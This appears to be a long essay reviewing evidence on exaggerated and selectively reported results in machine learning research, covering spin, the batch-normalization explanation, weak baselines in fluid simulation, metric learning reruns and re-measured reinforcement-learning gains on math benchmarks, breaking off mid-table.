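Critical papers, those scoring −0.3 or lower, received more citations than the average paper of the same year, and those scoring −0.6 or lower were more likely to be accepted. This fits Karl and colleagues' view that readers value reports of existing methods failing. But strongly critical papers are very rare, and perhaps only researchers with an unusually good case write them, so we can't assume that reporting that Reread did not work would be rewarded in the same way.

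### Claims that go further than the evidence

Medical researchers have been studying spin for longer, which they define as wording that makes findings look more favourable than the data support. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 earlier reports, found the highest rates in clinical trials, where authors may present a statistically nonsignificant result so that the treatment still looks good. The reports define spin differently, so their rates are hard to compare.

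Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards*, looked for spin in 152 studies from 2018 and 2019 that used machine learning to diagnose patients or predict their outcomes. Such models need external validation, a test on patients from outside the group used to develop them, because they may have learned the peculiarities of one hospital. Of the 21 abstracts that recommended a model for daily practice, 20 came from studies with no external validation. Of 133 main texts, 74 recommended a model without external validation. Three quarters of the abstracts that reported how well a model distinguished patients with the condition or outcome from those without it gave no margin of error.

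Twenty-one abstracts is a small sample, but the measure is a good one because it records a fact, whether a study tested its model on other patients, and doesn't depend on judging whether a phrase is too strong. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, a review of 62 cancer studies from 2019, used both kinds of evidence. It found overly strong or leading words in 56% of the studies. In 27%, the results did not match the methods section because the authors had added analyses or reported them selectively. This mismatch is closer to a hidden negative result than strong wording is, and reviewers could detect it only because the plans and results were described in the same paper.

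Most of the other practices in these two reviews exaggerate a success. For example, an author can sincerely recommend a model that nobody has tested at a second hospital, because it has not failed there. Andaur Navarro and colleagues called for a way to identify spin in studies of prediction models, and researchers now have one, called SPIN-PM. *Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Models for Healthcare‐Associated Infection Prediction*, the plan for a review of models used in intensive care, adopts it.

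In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the detection of overstated claims across machine learning. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. Eight language models searched the rest of each paper for evidence and scored every claim from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), both with and without the peer reviewers' comments. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict the scores.

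They demonstrated it on a paper Xiao co-wrote about how language models represent sentences as points in space. The paper's evidence consisted of measurements and plots. The model gave a score of 0.85 to the claim that "we formally prove" the points converge at the origin, since the paper contained no such proof. The score fell to 0.1 when the claim was that observations suggest movement towards the origin as one of several processes.

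Two human evaluators checked the scores on 30 claims, and their agreement with the models was 0.62 (Krippendorff's alpha). That is respectable for judgments of degree, though the sample is small. James and colleagues offer the scores as a prompt for closer reading and give no overall rate of exaggeration. Their method also checks claims only against the results a paper reports, so it can't detect omitted results. If Reread's developers deleted the code requests and the short questions from their table, the sentence "Reread improves accuracy" would match every remaining number and could well score near 0.

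### Speculation offered as explanation

Lipton and Steinhardt object to guesses presented as explanations. They suspect that authors with impressive results feel free to guess at what produced them, or, as they put it, that "strong results excuse weak arguments". Their essay can't show how common this is because they chose their examples by hand, mostly from well-known researchers and their own papers to avoid embarrassing students. But other researchers later tested their main example, batch normalization, in detail.

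Each layer of a neural network receives its inputs from the layers before it, and these inputs change whenever training adjusts the earlier layers. Batch normalization rescales them. For a value *x*, it takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over a small batch of examples and computes

*y* = γ(*x* − μ)/σ + β

where the network learns the numbers γ and β during training. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced the technique in *Batch Normalization* (2015), matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier with only 7% of the training steps. They explained this by internal covariate shift, which they defined as the change in the distribution of a network's activations that results from changes in its parameters during training. On this account, every layer is chasing a moving target, and normalization holds the target still.

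If batch normalization helps by keeping the inputs to each layer stable, making those inputs unstable again should remove the benefit. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalized layer, changing the noise's mean and spread at every step. The layer inputs became less stable than in a network without normalization, but the network still trained almost as well as one with normalization and no noise, and much better than the unnormalized network. With the same amount of noise, the unnormalized network could not train at all.

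Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shift itself, using a more precise definition. They computed the adjustment *G* that training would make to a layer, updated all the earlier layers, and then computed the new adjustment *G*′. They defined the shift as the size of the difference, ‖*G* − *G*′‖. Normalized networks had as much shift as ordinary ones, and often more. In a simplified network of 25 linear layers, the ordinary version had almost none, while in the normalized version *G* and *G*′ were nearly unrelated.

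"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" (Santurkar et al., 2018) proposes that batch normalization makes the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, change more smoothly as the parameters change, so training can take larger steps without the slope changing unexpectedly. The paper measures this effect and proves that it occurs under certain conditions. It also tests other ways of normalizing, which had a similar smoothing effect and trained about as well as batch normalization, even though they shifted the distributions of layer inputs more than no normalization did. This is much better evidence than there was for the original explanation, that batch normalization works by reducing such shifts, but it mostly shows that smoothness and fast training occur together.

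A defender of the first explanation could reply that Santurkar and colleagues measured the wrong thing. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) explains the technique's success without internal covariate shift, but does not deny that the shift exists, and notes that the term is vague enough to be hard to falsify. Because Ioffe and Szegedy never settled how to measure the shift, no single measurement can conclusively count against it. An excuse for a failed method can be hard to refute for the same reason. "The method needs a more suitable setting" fits any result, unlike "our network saw too little code", which is at least specific enough to test.

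Some textbooks and papers still say that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift, despite tests that cast doubt on this explanation. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, concluded that the explanation did not seem valid, but in November 2026 another textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), presented batch normalization as a way to resolve internal covariate shift. *A systematic benchmarking of deep transfer learning architectures and optimization strategies*, a paper on detecting COVID-19 from lung ultrasound images, lists both a smoother objective and a smaller shift among the technique's advantages. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) cites Santurkar and colleagues for "additional benefits beyond distributional stability", although their main finding was that stability had little to do with the benefits. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models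 in Economics and Finance* (2026) is more careful, calling the two explanations complementary and the one about smoothness more directly testable.

Four texts can't show how widespread the old account still is, but they do show that people can keep repeating a guess for years after a direct test has gone against it. The guess about batch normalization was also especially likely to be tested, because the method worked. By 2018 most deep networks used it, so many people wanted to know why it worked. But hardly anyone would spend months checking why Reread had failed on code.

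*Dive into Deep Learning* adds, fairly, that Ioffe and Szegedy's internal covariate shift deserves no more criticism than the thousands of equally vague claims that appear in machine learning papers every year. Authors can avoid this problem with little effort. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced dropout, another training technique, for comparing it with sexual reproduction only in a section labelled "Motivation", where readers would not mistake the comparison for a finding. They also suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work.

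### Failures that nobody wrote down

All these studies depend on what authors chose to print. If Reread's developers dropped the datasets on which their method lost, they could truthfully write in the Limitations section that they evaluated it only on long texts. Thaeprasit and colleagues' model would label this a scope limitation. A group that never tried short texts could write the same sentence, and a reader couldn't tell the two cases apart. Some of the scope limitations in those 16,067 papers may therefore reflect unreported negative results, but readers can't tell from the sections how many.

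Reviewers can catch some of the limitations that authors leave out. *BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, 2025) argues that authors underreport their limitations and hedge the ones they do report, so its collection also includes reviewers' comments on 2,802 NeurIPS papers. A language model extracted an average of 8 limitations from a paper and 10 from its reviews. These averages don't show how much the lists overlap, and some of the reviewers' objections may be mistaken. A good reviewer can notice that a baseline is missing or ask why there are no code requests. But reviewers normally work from the submitted paper, so they can't see that the authors ran the baseline with only one setting, or that an earlier version of the method lost.

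Reviewers never see a project that its developers abandoned. Finding these kinds of failures requires evidence from outside the paper, such as the original plan, the experiment logs, or a new run in which the baseline gets as many tries as the proposed method.

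## What systematic reviews find about baselines and missing results

Someone who reads a single paper rarely knows how hard its authors tried to make the baseline work. Specialists who read every paper on one narrow problem, and who know how well the older methods perform, can judge this better. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) took this approach to research that uses machine learning to simulate fluids.

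Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as the velocity of moving air or water change across space and time. Engineers usually solve these equations approximately. A standard solver divides space into a grid of cells and time into short steps, then updates every cell at every step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Machine learning researchers typically train a neural network on solutions from a standard solver, hoping the network will produce good enough solutions faster.

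### Two rules for a fair comparison

McGreivy and Hakim's equal-accuracy rule requires authors to compare the two methods at either the same accuracy or the same running time. Suppose a standard solver takes 64 seconds on a grid of 256 by 256 cells, with an error of 0.1%. A network trained on its solutions takes 1 second, with an error of 1.6%, and its developers announce a 64-fold speedup. But the standard solver also takes 1 second on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which has a sixteenth as many cells and allows time steps four times as long. If the solver's error grows with the square of the cell width, as it does for many methods, its error on this grid is also 1.6%, so the network is neither faster nor more accurate.

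The efficient-method rule requires a comparison with a standard solver that is fast for the equation being solved. Kochkov and co-authors reported that their learned solver was 40 to 80 times faster than a finite-volume solver, a common general type. They properly compared the two at equal accuracy, but a pseudo-spectral solver, which represents the flow as a sum of waves, suits that problem much better. Some of the same researchers later found that a pseudo-spectral solver beat a similar learned solver.

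A comparison can follow both rules and still describe a network that saves nobody any time, because somebody has to generate the training data and train the network first. McGreivy and Hakim recommend, but do not require, that authors report how many solutions a user needs before the network pays for itself. If data and training take *C* seconds, the standard solver takes *t* seconds per solution, and the network is *s* times faster, that number is

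*N* = *C* / [*t*(1 − 1/*s*)]

If a network takes 100 hours to prepare and a standard solver takes 1 second per solution, a network that is 7 times faster than the solver makes up for its preparation time after 420,000 solutions. One that is 1,000 times faster still needs about 360,000, because nearly all of its total time is preparation.

### How often the baselines were weak

McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper available by April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a closely related measure such as grid size, with that of a standard solver. They examined 358 candidates and found 82 that qualified. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, 4 that it did worse, and 2 reported similar or mixed performance.

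Of the 76 papers claiming a win, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 made a fair comparison and 2 were doubtful. More than 40 broke the equal-accuracy rule, 25 broke the efficient-method rule, and some broke both. The largest speedup given as a main result in the 14 fair papers was about fivefold, while the other papers claimed speedups of up to a millionfold.

The two physicists also repeated the comparison in ten papers with a stronger baseline. It beat the learned solver in seven of them. Six of the ten show the range of outcomes:

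| Problem | Published result for the learned solver | Result against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions (Fourier neural operator) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Fluid flow in two dimensions (Kochkov and co-authors) | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Advection, the transport of a substance by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
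| Burgers' equation, with another learned solver | Needs 4–8 times fewer unknowns | Needs 2–4 times fewer unknowns |
| Poisson's equation, used to compute pressure | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

Even the sevenfold advantage in the top row compares a network on a graphics processor with a standard solver on a laptop's ordinary processor.

The seven-in-ten figure is not an estimate for the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, where standard solvers perform best. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI-driven physics simulations, replied to the review that machine learning may do better on complex industrial problems, a possibility the ten reproductions don't test.

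The 79% rests on the judgment of two people who had already made up their minds. In a 2022 conference abstract, *In Computational Physics, Machine Learning Research is a Speculative Bubble*, they had written that all the most impressive and most cited papers used an inferior baseline or none. But when they were unsure whether a paper had followed a rule, they passed it, and they published their reasons for every rating. One of the papers they passed was the third most cited of the 76, which contradicts their earlier claim. They also wrote to each paper's authors. Fifteen replied, six of them to disagree, and they changed six ratings in response. Checking the equal-accuracy rule also takes little expert judgment, since a reader can usually see whether the authors ran the standard solver on a coarser grid. Violations of that rule alone account for more than half of the 76 papers.

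### Do so many wins mean that losses are missing?

McGreivy and Hakim argue that the literature also hides negative results. As one piece of evidence, they examined the abstracts of the 400 papers that cited Kochkov and co-authors' paper. Of the 232 abstracts that described results as good or bad, 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both kinds, and none gave only negative ones. They note that this share of positive results is unusually high compared with other sciences.

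That comparison is loose. In psychology or medicine, a positive result usually means that the data supported a hypothesis, while in these abstracts it means that a proposed method worked. Developers normally keep improving a method until it works, so a paper about the finished version will report a success even if nobody meant to hide the earlier attempts. Papers that cite a celebrated success may also be more optimistic than the rest of the field.

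Weak baselines could explain much of why 76 of the 82 papers report a win, even if every study was published. A weak baseline is easy to beat, so many of the researchers may never have had a negative result to hide. If stronger baselines reversed seven in ten of the 60 unfair comparisons, as they did in the reproductions, only 34 of the 82 papers would report a win. This is a rough illustration, since the ten reproduced papers weren't typical. The search also favoured well-known authors and papers that cited a few key works, so it may have missed obscure papers with worse results.

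To look for outcome reporting bias more directly, McGreivy and Hakim compared two groups of papers. Sample A contains the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver. Sample B contains 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs, which learn a solution by training a network to satisfy the equation itself. PINNs are usually far slower than standard solvers. McGreivy and Hakim argue that the sample B researchers must have known this, because they had run a standard solver to check their PINNs' accuracy. If researchers reported speed regardless of the result, both groups should mention it about equally often. But 61 of the 76 abstracts in sample A (80%) compared speed with a standard solver, against 5 of the 60 in sample B (8%). Only 7 papers in sample B made the comparison anywhere in the paper.

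The way the samples were built exaggerates this contrast. Papers had to compare speed to enter sample A, but not to enter sample B. Of the seven papers in sample B that did compare speed, five mentioned it in the abstract (71%), close to the 80% in sample A. The abstracts therefore add little to the main finding, that 53 papers on a slow method did not report its speed. Judging whether that is unusual would require the number of papers on other learned solvers that reported accuracy but not speed, and McGreivy and Hakim excluded such papers without counting them.

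Authors may also see no need to say that PINNs are slow if everyone in the field knows it. But most of the papers in sample B were trying to make PINNs faster, so a comparison with the standard solver was relevant, and a newcomer would have wanted one. McGreivy and Hakim also left out eight papers claiming that PINNs did better. Adding them would raise the share of abstracts comparing speed to 19% at most.

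The best evidence of selective reporting comes from the papers themselves. Three compared their method with a weaker baseline in the abstract and a stronger one in the results or appendix, so the researchers had the less flattering comparison but chose not to put it first. McGreivy and Hakim judged that six papers, including one of those three, gave running times for only some of their equations. These cases are fairly direct evidence of outcome reporting bias. The evidence for publication bias is weaker, because a review of published papers can't count the unpublished ones.

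### One researcher's unpublished failures

In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy reports a few of the missing results himself. As a doctoral student in 2019, he read the influential paper that introduced PINNs and tried the method on the equations of plasma physics. He replaced one of the paper's examples, Burgers' equation, with another very simple equation, and the network's answer looked nothing like the exact solution. After a lot of tuning, he got an answer that looked right, but no amount of tuning helped on a slightly harder equation. A friend at another university reported failing with PINNs too.

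McGreivy presented these failures only on a poster at an obscure conference. He says the inventors of PINNs had also seen settings that worked well on one equation fail on another, but showed no failures in their paper. By his account, it took four years for anyone to publish a paper on how PINNs fail. That paper now has almost a thousand citations, which he takes to mean that many others had run into the same trouble. The citations do show that researchers wanted the information, though they can't confirm his interpretation.

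He then moved on to grid-based learned solvers and encountered the weak baselines that he and Hakim later counted. Stephan Hoyer, whose team at Google Research had independently reached similar conclusions, called the pair's review a good summary of why he had left the topic for weather and climate modelling.

McGreivy's experience shows how publication bias can arise even when no journal rejects a paper. He had failed to get a method working as a student without an adviser, and it is hard to tell whether such a failure is due to the method or to inexperience. His review could not have detected this failure, because it excluded PINNs and presentations.

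### Tuning that nobody documented

Physicists can rerun a solver with a coarser grid to see whether a baseline was weak. In most fields it is easier to check whether authors say that they tuned it. Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024), in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, examined 56 papers from leading software engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022. All of them used deep learning to predict or locate faults in programs. The reviewers read each paper and any code published with it, and recorded what the authors disclosed about hyperparameters:

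| Papers that disclose | For the proposed model | For the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they tuned hyperparameters | 73% | 22% |
| The range of settings they searched | 25% | 6% |
| The best settings they found | 7% | 0% |

The published code showed the same imbalance. Of the 36 papers with a working code repository, 35 included code for the proposed model, but about three quarters left out the baselines.

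Mukhtar and colleagues checked what the papers documented and did not retrain any models, so their figures don't show that 78% of the papers neglected their baselines. Some authors may have tuned everything but described only their own method because it was the paper's subject. But tuning several baselines on several datasets can take days or weeks. Mukhtar and colleagues find it surprising that authors would do that much work without mentioning it, and they suspect that some didn't do it. Other authors may have copied the baselines' scores from earlier papers, in which case the baselines could have been tuned well but tested on differently prepared data.

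If Reread's developers had published in this field after giving their own method forty tries and the ordinary filter one, their paper would have looked like most of the others, and readers could not have told that the comparison was unfair. There is some reason to suspect that weak baselines do explain some of the reported advantages. According to *Can AI be Easy?* (2026), software engineering studies have repeatedly found that a complex method's advantage shrinks when it is compared with a carefully built simple one. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), baselines built by language models matched or beat the published deep learning method on 12 of 36 scientific tasks.

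### Whether "state of the art" has statistical support

Even with a well-tuned baseline, a higher average score may not mean much. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, found the phrase "state of the art" or a variant in 20% to 41% of the abstracts at six major AI conferences in 2025. Some of these abstracts may use it only to describe their competitors. Readers tend to understand such a claim as more than a slightly higher average, so Oh tested whether three further properties hold when one model outscores another on a benchmark:

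- The average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across datasets.
- The leader wins on more than 60% of the datasets.
- Reversing the ranking requires removing more than 20% of the datasets.

In Reread's original results, the ordinary filter leads by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 between datasets. The ratio of the lead to the standard deviation is 0.29, which passes. The lead also passes the test of removing datasets, because at least two of the five must be removed to reverse the ranking. However, the filter wins on only three datasets, exactly 60%, so its lead fails the consistency test and Oh would call it fragile.

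Oh applied the tests to ten public rankings covering language, speech, images, video, tables and forecasting, usually comparing every pair among the top 20 models. Between 39% and 75% of the pairs failed at least one test, depending on the ranking, and about 52% of the roughly 1,700 pairs failed overall. On a language benchmark with 57 subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, where a claim to be the state of the art is most likely. Using more of the subjects did not make failures rarer. On a forecasting benchmark, 62% of the pairs failed when Oh measured performance by the average size of the errors and 75% when he used their squares, which give more weight to a few large mistakes.

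These percentages are shares of ranked pairs of models, not of papers. In many of the pairs, nobody claimed the two models were far apart, and a pair counts as fragile if it fails any one of the three tests. A pair can also fail for a harmless reason. For example, a model that does much better on half the tasks and slightly worse on the others may be the right choice for someone who needs all of them. Oh accepts that averages are useful for choosing a model and objects only to the broader claim.

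The tests also depend on every dataset being reported. If Reread's developers leave out the code requests and the short questions, Reread passes all three tests, because it leads by 0.5 points on the remaining three datasets, wins on two of them, and keeps its lead unless two more are removed.

### What is known about safety and interpretability papers

No comparable review of safety or interpretability research appears to exist as of December 2026. Nobody seems to have counted, in a large sample of papers on probes, sparse autoencoders or monitoring tools, how many compared these methods with a strong baseline or how many left out unfavourable results. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) systematically reviews safety research, but it maps the risks that researchers study and the remedies they propose. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits academic tests of AI for different problems, namely outdated or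 lesser models and unreported configurations.

The closest thing to a systematic review for interpretability is a survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining machine learning models, all from three leading conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 74% claimed to compare with existing methods, and only 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model being explained. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

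These figures record what authors claim to have done. A paper that compares a new method with one badly tuned baseline would count among the 74%, and all 76 papers on fluids would meet the same criterion. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that many interpretability papers lack rigorous comparisons with alternatives, but doesn't give a number.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, comes closest to measuring missing results. He scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on several research practices. All eight scored 0 for full reporting, which covers failures and null results as well as conflicts of interest and a record of corrections. In a separate pilot of ten papers, one met his standard for complete reporting and none cited an independent check of its main claim. A paper can fail that standard because its main outcome wasn't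 fixed in advance, even if it leaves nothing out. With only ten papers, the true share reporting completely could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. Navaie coded the pilot alone, and a second person scored only three of the first eight papers. He calls the results indicative and is preparing a larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders.

For now, the other fields are the best guide available, because safety researchers share their habits. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, about a third of them on interpretability. Of these, 97% appeared at machine learning and language processing venues, and 94% relied on automated metrics. Safety researchers therefore mostly publish in the same places as other machine learning researchers, are judged by similar reviewers, and have the same freedom to choose settings and datasets. They probably don't tune their baselines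 much more carefully.

The 79% figure does not carry over to safety research. McGreivy and Hakim attribute part of the problem in their field to machine learning researchers, who often lack the expertise to choose a good numerical solver. A safety researcher who wants a baseline for a probe can usually find a simple classifier without such specialized knowledge. But outsiders can measure a fluid simulation's running time and error, and so can show that a comparison was unfair. When an interpretability method labels a feature "deception", there may be no agreed measure of whether the label is right, so a weak baseline would be harder to expose.

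About a fifth of the papers in *Whose Safety?* are on red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. These researchers succeed when an existing safeguard fails, so the usual incentives could lead them to exaggerate failures. For example, they might attack a badly configured defence or leave out the models on which their attacks failed. A review that counted only exaggerated successes of new safety methods would miss this.

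## What happens when baselines get equal effort

Only a new experiment can measure how much a result depended on a weak baseline. Researchers rerun several published methods in the same code on the same data, giving each the same number of tries at finding good settings. Most of the reruns described here put many methods through one procedure, whereas McGreivy and Hakim's ten reproductions checked fluid solvers one paper at a time.

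### Metric learning in 2020

The best-known early example is *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020). In metric learning, a network turns each image into a point in space, so that images of the same kind of thing lie close together. A search engine can then find similar images by looking for the nearest points. Most papers in the field proposed a new loss function.

Two loss functions from 2006 served as the usual baselines. The contrastive loss takes pairs of images, pulls matching ones together and pushes the others apart. The triplet loss takes three images and equals

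max(0, *d*₁ − *d*₂ + *m*)

where *d*₁ is the distance from one image to another of the same kind, *d*₂ is its distance to an image of a different kind, and *m* is a margin that the researcher sets. Once the different image is farther away by at least *m*, the loss is zero. Many papers reported that their new loss more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, or beat the triplet loss by nearly half.

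Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 loss functions, one of them also in combination with a method for picking informative pairs. They used the same pretrained network, image processing and batch size for all of them. An automatic search tried 50 settings for each, scoring every setting by cross-validation: it divided the training categories into four parts and used each part in turn for validation. Only then did the researchers measure performance on the test categories, averaging ten training runs with the best settings. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour was of the same kind:

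| Test images | Contrastive loss (2006) | Triplet loss (2006) | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| Products | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 |

On the bird dataset, the contrastive loss beat everything published in the following 13 years. On the other two datasets, the best newer method improved on it by less than 5% in relative terms. These gains are real progress, since the margins of error were around half a point or less, but they are far smaller than a doubling.

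Much of the claimed progress came from low baseline scores that seem to originate in a single 2016 paper. Its code used only a small fraction of the possible pairs and triplets in each batch, and set the margin *m* to 1 when the best value is usually around 0.1. Later papers mostly copied these scores instead of running the old methods again. Some also gave their own method a better starting network. One widely cited 2017 paper used a network that scored 48.7 on the bird dataset before any metric learning, while its competitors had used one that scored 41.1. Most papers also had no validation set and chose their settings by test score.

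Musgrave and colleagues add that if one of these papers offers a theory of why its method gains accuracy, and the gain turns out not to exist, the theory must be wrong too.

### Reasoning models and thirty-question tests

Researchers have since applied similar checks to language models that solve mathematics problems. Many of these models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. Developers often measure progress on AIME, an American competition exam. The 2024 edition has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

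In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine such models with 20 seeds each. The seed here fixes the random choices a model makes while writing its answers, so the same trained model can score differently with each seed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40 questions. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random those choices are, also moved scores by up to 15 points. One model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between five computing clusters, even when averaged over several seeds. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

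They then re-measured published models on the same software and hardware, tuning settings such as temperature for each one. Several models had started from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already been trained to reason. The Open-RS developers had reported that their three models gained 10 to 15 points over it on some tests. In the re-run, R1-Distill averaged 28.7 on AIME 2024 and the Open-RS models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7, with standard deviations of 5 to 8 points between runs. The differences were not statistically significant. Another model, DeepScaleR, did improve on R1-Distill, scoring 37.0 against 28.7 on AIME 2024 and 30.3 against 22.3 on the 2025 exam.

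Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a base model, one that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. For example, Oat-Zero raised the score of Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 to 79.4 on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. But Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9. Open-Reasoner-Zero was an exception, beating the instruction-tuned version of its base model on five of the six tests.

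### Seven reinforcement learning papers

In 2025, several papers reported that reinforcement learning worked with almost no information about which answers were right. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al.), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al.), training a smaller model on a single problem raised its score from 36.0 to 73.6.

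Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined these two papers and five others in an essay the same year. They compared the score that each paper gave for the untrained model with the score in the model's official release or in "A Sober Look", which Prabhu co-wrote. In most of the papers the untrained model's score was much too low, and in several the trained model scored below the properly measured untrained one. The table shows three MATH-500 results from the two papers:

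| Experiment | Untrained, as reported | Untrained, re-measured | Trained, as reported | Gain reported | Gain over re-measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, random rewards, 7B model | about 49 | 64.3 | about 70 | 21 | 6 |
| Wang and colleagues, one problem, 1.5B model | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 38 | 22 |
| Wang and colleagues, one problem, 7B model | 51.0 | 64.3 | 79.2 | 28 | 15 |

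All three gains shrink, but none vanishes. The last column also mixes two measuring procedures, because nobody had re-scored the trained models. A critic of the essay objected that a better procedure might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, and leave the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that it would be better to score both models the same way, but said that as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. They accepted the critic's milder conclusion that the papers had given too little evidence for their claims. The re-measured score looks sound for the larger model, since two other papers, SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero, also report about 64.

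Some of the official scores came from prompts that included worked examples, which the trained models may not have had. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

### How the original authors responded

Wang and colleagues had tested part of this objection themselves. They trained the small model with a reward for any answer that the checking program could find, right or wrong. This reward alone raised the model's score from 36.0 to 65.0 with about 1,200 problems. They now report in the abstract of the NeurIPS version that 8.6 points of the improvement go beyond format correction (73.6 minus 65.0). So the model achieved more than three quarters of the headline gain without being told which answers were correct.

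They also put the training problem and its solution into the prompt of the untrained 7B model, which then scored 75.4, compared with 79.2 after training on that problem. The 1.5B model scored only 59.0 with the same prompt, so training added much more there.

The untrained model was failing to give correct answers, rather than writing them in the wrong place as the word "format" can suggest. Wang and colleagues had another language model read its full responses, and that model found correct answers in 35.8% of them, almost exactly the official score. One likely reason for the failures is that about 40% of the responses ended in long repetitions, which may have kept the untrained model from reaching an answer.

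*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that the random-reward findings hold with several prompts. But it also reports that filling the prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained 7B model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards had. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues wrote that training Qwen models with random rewards can produce large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control. If a new reward does no better than a random one, the model has not learned from what the reward measures.

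### Scoring the same answers twice

The critic's objection can be tested directly by scoring the untrained and trained models' answers by the same rules. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) did this with released models that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning and then took multiple-choice tests in other subjects. Scoring programs often look for the answer inside a box, a piece of mathematical notation that trained models learn to use. On one science question, the untrained model wrote "The correct answer is B" and the trained model put B in a box. A program that reads only boxes marks the untrained model wrong, even though both models gave the correct answer.

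Lyu scored the same stored answers with programs copied from public code and then with a program that accepts an answer either in a box or in the text. The share of a gain due to format is (*g* − *f*)/*g*, where *g* is the gain measured with the public program and *f* is the gain measured with Lyu's. On 500 science questions, the gain was 30.6 points with one public program and 9.8 with Lyu's, so format accounted for 68%. Over 46 comparisons from four pairs of models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, a format share of 82%. To guard against bias in the new program, Lyu also had language models read a sample of the responses, with the source of each response hidden. The format share based on these readings was 77%.

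These results don't explain the MATH-500 scores in the table of reinforcement learning gains. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, both the untrained and the trained models in Lyu's study boxed nearly all the answers they stated, and the format gain was close to zero for scoring programs that read only boxed answers. Lyu also wrote the prompts and applied some scoring programs to tests that the programs' developers had not used them for, so the 82% does not measure the error in any published figure. In a larger pair of 32-billion-parameter models, almost none of the gain came from format.

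### When random rewards do work

Correcting the baseline still leaves some gain from random rewards, and researchers disagree about why. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares three explanations:

- Shao and colleagues blame a quirk of the training algorithm that strengthens habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing program code, and with random rewards the share of such solutions rose from 65% to over 90%.
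- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, managed 3.8%.
- Strong models may improve under almost any reward, whichever family they belong to.

In work presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested when such surprising findings hold. They measured how well a model could already do a task by its pass@*k* score, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Their prediction was that unreliable rewards would help only where this score was already high. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on mathematics and logic problems with correct, random and deliberately incorrect rewards. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

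| Model and task | Before training | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
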